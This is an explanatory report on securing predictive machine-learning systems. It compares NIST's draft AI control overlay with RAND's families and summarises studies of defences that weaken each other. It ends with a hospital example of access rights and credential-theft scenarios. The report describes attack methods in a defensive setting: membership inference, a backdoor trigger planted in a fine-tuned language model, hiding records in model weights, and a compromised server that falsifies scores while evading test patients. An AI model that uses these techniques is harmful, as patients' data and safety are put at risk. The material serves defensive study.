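NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts part of it to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the January draft outline whose monitoring advice came up earlier, does this for predictive AI. NIST labels each control with the stages it applies to: model training, model deployment and model maintenance (updates after release). Some controls are labelled "continuous" instead.

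The outline covers 11 controls, none of which applies to only one stage. Five are continuous, including least privilege and automated monitoring. Baseline configuration, an approved record of the software, data pipelines and settings in use, applies to training and maintenance. Threat modelling applies to training and deployment. The control against exfiltration, which means copying data or models out without permission, applies to deployment and maintenance.

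A stage may still need a control that isn't labelled for it. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do serious but not severe harm. The labels only show where AI adds something to those controls. The set includes baseline configuration, so a production system should already have one. Even so, the label on that control looks too narrow. Changing one setting, such as the bank's blocking threshold, can alter how a live model behaves, so the production system's baseline configuration should include the model's settings too.

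RAND divides a system's life into design, development, deployment and operation, and sorts controls into 15 families. It deliberately repeats eleven of these in all four phases, because the same family may need different tools and decisions in each. Input validation, for example, can mean looking for planted labels before training and rejecting impossible payments afterwards.

The table compares the two catalogues. The matches are approximate because RAND's families are broader than NIST's controls.

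| Safeguard | NIST's draft | Closest RAND family |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Continuous | All four phases |
| Approved configuration | Training and maintenance | All four phases |
| Preventing exfiltration | Deployment and maintenance | All four phases, as network boundaries |
| Real-time monitoring | Continuous | Deployment and operation |

RAND's list helps a team remember every phase, but because it places most control families in every phase, it gives little help in deciding what to leave out. NIST's outline is more specific but unfinished. It lists nearly 50 further controls, including provenance and differential privacy, without assigning them to stages. A team could start with RAND's 15 families, write down what each requires in training and in production, and then look up the details in SP 800-53.

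NIST is behind schedule with the fuller drafts. It first aimed to publish one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and the January outline moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than that outline when NIST updated the page on 20 October. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change documents it had already issued.

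On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its next attack taxonomy, which focuses on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December. NIST plans to complete the overlays in 2027, but it may have to revise the outline first because the outline links each control to attack numbers in the 2025 taxonomy.

### The disagreement over exfiltration during training

The assumption that theft may do less harm during training did not apply to the bank, but it may apply to other organisations. NIST adds that ordinary IT security may be able to prevent theft at that stage. OWASP, by contrast, is concerned about the sensitive data that the development environment typically holds.

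NIST's reasoning mixes the likelihood of a theft with the harm it would do. A good firewall makes theft less likely, but it does not reduce the number of people affected if a thief gets through. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records of 400,000 past admissions and uses it to score 150 patients a day as they leave. A thief who went unnoticed in the production system for 30 days could collect 4,500 records, while one in the training store could take all 400,000. If the records are equally sensitive, the training store is the smaller risk only when a theft there is at least 89 times less likely.

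NIST's assumption is reasonable for one of its two examples, a model that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings, because stolen readings would reveal little about anybody. It is also reasonable for public or properly made synthetic data. OWASP's assumption fits better for NIST's other example, a model that screens job applicants' CVs, because past CVs are sensitive wherever the employer keeps them. It fits better still if the employer trains on rented machines, because the employer then has to send the CVs to a cloud company.

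NIST and OWASP disagree partly because they have different kinds of theft in mind. In deployment, NIST is mainly concerned with data that leak through use of the model, as when an attacker's queries extract training records. Outsiders can do this only once they can query the model, so the deployment label makes sense. OWASP is also concerned with thieves who copy files. The hospital needs to limit outbound traffic in both phases and test for leaks through queries before release. Where a system learns continuously or searches a retrieval store, production also contains sensitive data, and neither assumption justifies weaker protection in either phase.

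### When one defence weakens another

Safeguards also affect each other, sometimes across phases. Adversarial training, for example, takes place before release to protect a model from altered inputs in production. Instead of minimising the ordinary loss, it minimises

(1/n) × Σ max loss(f(xᵢ + δ, w), yᵢ),

where the maximum covers every change δ up to a chosen size. The model therefore has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each training record. Records outside the training data get no such treatment, and an attacker can use the difference to work out which records the model trained on.

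Song, Shokri and Mittal measured this effect for six defences on up to three image datasets in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019). All six made membership inference easier. The table shows the results for the best-known defence on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
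| Correct on training images | 100% | 99.99% |
| Correct on new images | 95.01% | 87.25% |
| Correct on altered training images | 0% | 96.08% |
| Correct on altered new images | 0% | 46.61% |
| Attacker's correct guesses about membership | 57.43% | 75.67% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the attacker's margin over chance rose from about 7 to 26 percentage points. The trained model resisted altered versions of nearly every training image but fewer than half of the others. An attacker can alter an image, see how confident the model remains, and use that to guess whether the image was in the training data. Training against changes a quarter as large reduced the attacker's accuracy to 66.54%, but protected the model only against those smaller changes.

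These models fitted their training images almost perfectly, and Song and colleagues reported average accuracy, not success at a very low false-positive rate. A small model that fits its training data less closely would probably leak less. But the study is good evidence that the same change can strengthen a model's defences in production and weaken the privacy of its training data.

Newer studies find a similar conflict in defences against model inversion. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made simple changes to existing attacks and recovered between 1.16 and 6.59 times as many training images from models trained on faces. The increase was largest for the defences with the best reported privacy. Under the adapted attacks, models that resisted altered inputs better also leaked more. *Reducing information dependency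 does not cause training data privacy* (2026) finds that recent defences against inversion work by making models rely on fragile features, which altered inputs can exploit. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can avoid the conflict.

*SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) suggests that overfitting and memorisation explain many of these side effects. If so, a defence that reduces memorisation should sometimes help against attacks it was not designed for.

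A test of private training supports this, within limits. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model with and without differential privacy to judge whether short texts from film reviews were positive or negative. They had planted a backdoor in some of the 67,349 training texts. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Poisoned texts | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
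|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training nearly eliminated the smallest attack, which used 67 texts, but had almost no effect on the largest. It limits the influence of each record, but thousands of records that push the weights in the same direction can still succeed together. The formal guarantee is too weak to explain the result with 67 texts, because ε = 1 per text gives only ε = 67 for the group. The protection is a practical effect of clipping and noise, so an attacker may find a way around it. Private training also lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by up to 7.6 percentage points at ε = 1 and 2.0 points at ε = 8.

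Waheed and colleagues also tested a filter that uses a language model to delete out-of-place words from both the training texts and the live inputs. The trigger then worked about 8% of the time or less, however many texts they had poisoned, and accuracy fell by about two points. But the trigger was the meaningless string "cf", which such a filter can easily detect. A trigger made of ordinary text, like the file paths in Hu and colleagues' attack, would probably be harder to remove.

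In a third experiment, adversarial training sometimes made models easier to copy by querying them. Some of the defended models were inaccurate or still vulnerable to altered inputs, so Waheed and colleagues call for further tests with stronger defences.

### The Landseer study of combined defences

Most earlier work tested defences in pairs. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can run longer combinations automatically. The researchers began with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code, four did not work with images and six had errors they could not fix. They connected 11 of the remaining 14 and ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with one small image classifier.

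Each defence acted before, during or after training, or in deployment. For each combination, Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy and the protection each defence was meant to provide. They then compared the results with and without a given defence, ignoring changes below 2% and calling those above 5% severe.

Eight of the 15 pairs of controls that earlier papers had studied conflicted, meaning that at least one measure got noticeably worse. Adversarial training, for example, conflicted with differential privacy and with watermarking, which plants marks in a model so its owner can recognise a stolen copy. Reasoning alone did not reliably predict the conflicts. An earlier team had predicted that adversarial training would combine well with removing backdoors after training, but a conflict appeared in both its own experiments and the Landseer experiments.

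The stage at which a defence acted also mattered. Removing unusual records before adversarial training made both defences work better. Watermarks worked better when engineers added them after removing unusual records, probably because these watermarks consist of deliberately odd training records, which a later filter would delete.

Defences applied before or during training changed the results of other defences in more than 95% of combinations, sometimes for the better. Sharma and colleagues suggest that defences applied later may be easier to combine.

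The findings may not apply to a bank's or a hospital's model, because the study covered only one dataset of small images and excluded defences for tabular data. It also used a privacy budget of ε = 50, which gives no meaningful guarantee, so its results for differential privacy may not hold at stricter budgets. For each defence, the study used the inventors' training settings, which may have caused some of the conflicts.

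Language models show similar conflicts. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) tested 144 ordered combinations of safety, privacy and fairness defences, and found that a later defence could preserve, strengthen or weaken an earlier one, depending on the pair, the order and the model. Engineers who add a defence should therefore repeat all the behaviour and privacy tests at the release gate, including those for risks that the new defence does not address.

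### Access rights for a hospital's readmission model

The hospital with 400,000 past admissions, an invented case, illustrates how to choose and combine controls. The hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days so that staff can telephone those at highest risk. It uses a logistic regression with 60 fields, such as age, diagnosis and earlier admissions, and retrains it four times a year in a separate training zone.

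When a patient leaves, the records system sends the 60 fields to the serving process, with a visit number instead of a name. The serving process returns a risk score, which the records system shows to the patient's clinicians. The records system starts every exchange, so the serving process never needs access to the patient database.

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists eight roles in secure machine learning, from business stakeholder to security engineer, with the duties and knowledge each requires. The list is useful for checking that somebody is responsible for each task. But all eight roles are for people, and the hospital also has to decide what its programs may do. In the table, the trainer is the data scientist who writes the training code.

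| Identity | Can read | Can create or change | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Raw admission records | Cleaning code, after review; corrections, with a second approval | Weights; release key; production |
| Trainer | Up to 500 prepared records a day, on screen only; accuracy reports | Training code, after review; can start approved runs | Raw records; test records; weights; production |
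| Training job | Prepared training records; approved code | A candidate model and a run log | Test records; the internet; production |
| Release approver | Provenance record; scan and test reports | The decision to sign or refuse | Patient records; the signing key itself |
| Serving process | The signed model; each patient's fields as they arrive | Scores; new log entries | Patient database; older logs; training zone |
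| Clinician | Scores for their own patients | Reports of scores that look wrong | Other patients' scores; weights; logs |
| Log reviewer | Redacted logs; full entries with approval | Case notes, kept apart from the logs | Training records; weights; release key |

A separate testing job reads the candidate model and the test records, and a release service holds the signing key. The limit of 500 records a day is a compromise. Trainers need to see real records to find errors but rarely need to read thousands, and a program can calculate totals and averages over the full set.

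### What a stolen trainer credential reaches

Suppose a thief tricks the trainer into entering a password on a fake login page and uses the account for ten days before anyone notices. The thief can view 5,000 prepared records, or 1.25% of the total. The records contain no names but could still identify some patients. Blocking downloads does not stop the thief from photographing the screen.

The thief can also submit malicious training code. If a careless reviewer approves it, the code runs as the training job and can read all the prepared training records, but the firewall stops it from sending them out directly.

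The code could instead hide patients' details in the weights, which later leave the zone through the release gate. Song and colleagues mention covert attacks of this kind in their review of privacy threats. A logistic regression with 60 fields has only 61 numbers, which take up 488 bytes at 8 bytes each. That is enough space for a few patients' details at most, and the model would probably fail its accuracy tests if the code filled it all. A neural network with 100 million weights could hide far more without an obvious loss of accuracy. The thief would still need a way to get the weights, because the trainer's account cannot read them.

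Malicious code could also plant a backdoor that the release tests miss, so code review is the most important barrier after the login, and the hospital should allow enough time for it. Without these limits, the thief might have used the trainer's password to read all the raw records and replace the live model in one step.

### What a stolen serving credential reaches

The serving process uses a key that expires after an hour and works only from the serving machine. A thief who finds an old copy in a log or backup can't use it, and would have to take over the machine to do damage.

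If that lasts ten days, the thief can read the fields of about 1,500 current patients and copy the weights. The thief cannot search the patient database, open older logs or enter the training zone. With the weights, the thief could try membership inference. Song and colleagues point out that this would reveal that somebody had been a patient at the hospital. A model this small probably reveals little about any one patient, but the hospital should measure how much it reveals before release.

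False scores are the more urgent danger. The thief cannot change the signed model, but a hostile program on the serving machine can ignore it and return low scores for patients who need a call. Checking the model's files would not reveal this. The records system can look for it by sending invented patients whose correct scores the hospital already knows. If the thief falsifies a tenth of all scores at random and the hospital sends 20 invented patients a day, the chance of catching at least one false score that day is

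1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The invented patients have to look real, or the thief can tell them apart, return correct scores for them and falsify the scores of real patients. A thief who falsifies only one patient's score would probably go undetected, so clinicians should still call anyone they are worried about, whatever the score.

The two thefts expose different patients and need different responses. After the first, the hospital cancels the trainer's account and reviews every code change and training run since the theft. After the second, it rebuilds the serving machine, issues a new key and recalculates the affected scores with the signed model. If both credentials come from the same login service, its administrators' accounts need the strongest protection.

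### What a small team should adopt first

RAND orders its detailed controls by how much risk they might remove, based on weighted lists of threats, but says an organisation's own order may differ. The order below suits the hospital and starts with low-cost measures that limit the two thefts. The times are rough estimates for a team that already has working IT support.

| Order | Control | Time to set up | Time to run |
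|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate accounts for people and programs; short-lived keys; strong logins for administrators | 3 days | 1 hour a month |
| 2 | Removal of unneeded fields; automatic deletion of working copies | 1 day | Almost none |
| 3 | Blocked outbound traffic from training machines | 2 days | 1 hour a month |
| 4 | Code review, signed releases and a tested fallback | 4 days | 3 hours a release |
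| 5 | Protected logs, a few alarms and invented test patients | 3 days | 2 hours a week |
| 6 | A separate training zone | 10 days, plus machines | 2 hours a month |

The first five controls take 13 days to set up and, with four releases a year, about 140 hours a year to run, or 17.5 eight-hour days. Most of the running time goes on logs and alarms. Setup and the first year of running together take about 30 working days, roughly a seventh of one person's time. The hospital can begin with strict controls in its existing development environment and add the separate zone when it can afford it.

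A team of three can divide the roles if it borrows one person. The data engineer and the trainer review each other's code, an IT operator approves releases, and the hospital's privacy officer reviews the logs. When the operator is on holiday, releases have to wait, which does little harm if the model changes only four times a year. The team should still agree in advance who can switch the model off in an emergency, because a delay could harm patients.

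The hospital can leave out adversarial training. Its own records system supplies the inputs, and few people would gain from altering them, while adversarial training could make it easier to discover who had been a patient. Differentially private training becomes worthwhile if the leak tests reveal a problem or the hospital moves to a larger model. The hospital can postpone confidential computing unless it rents its training machines.
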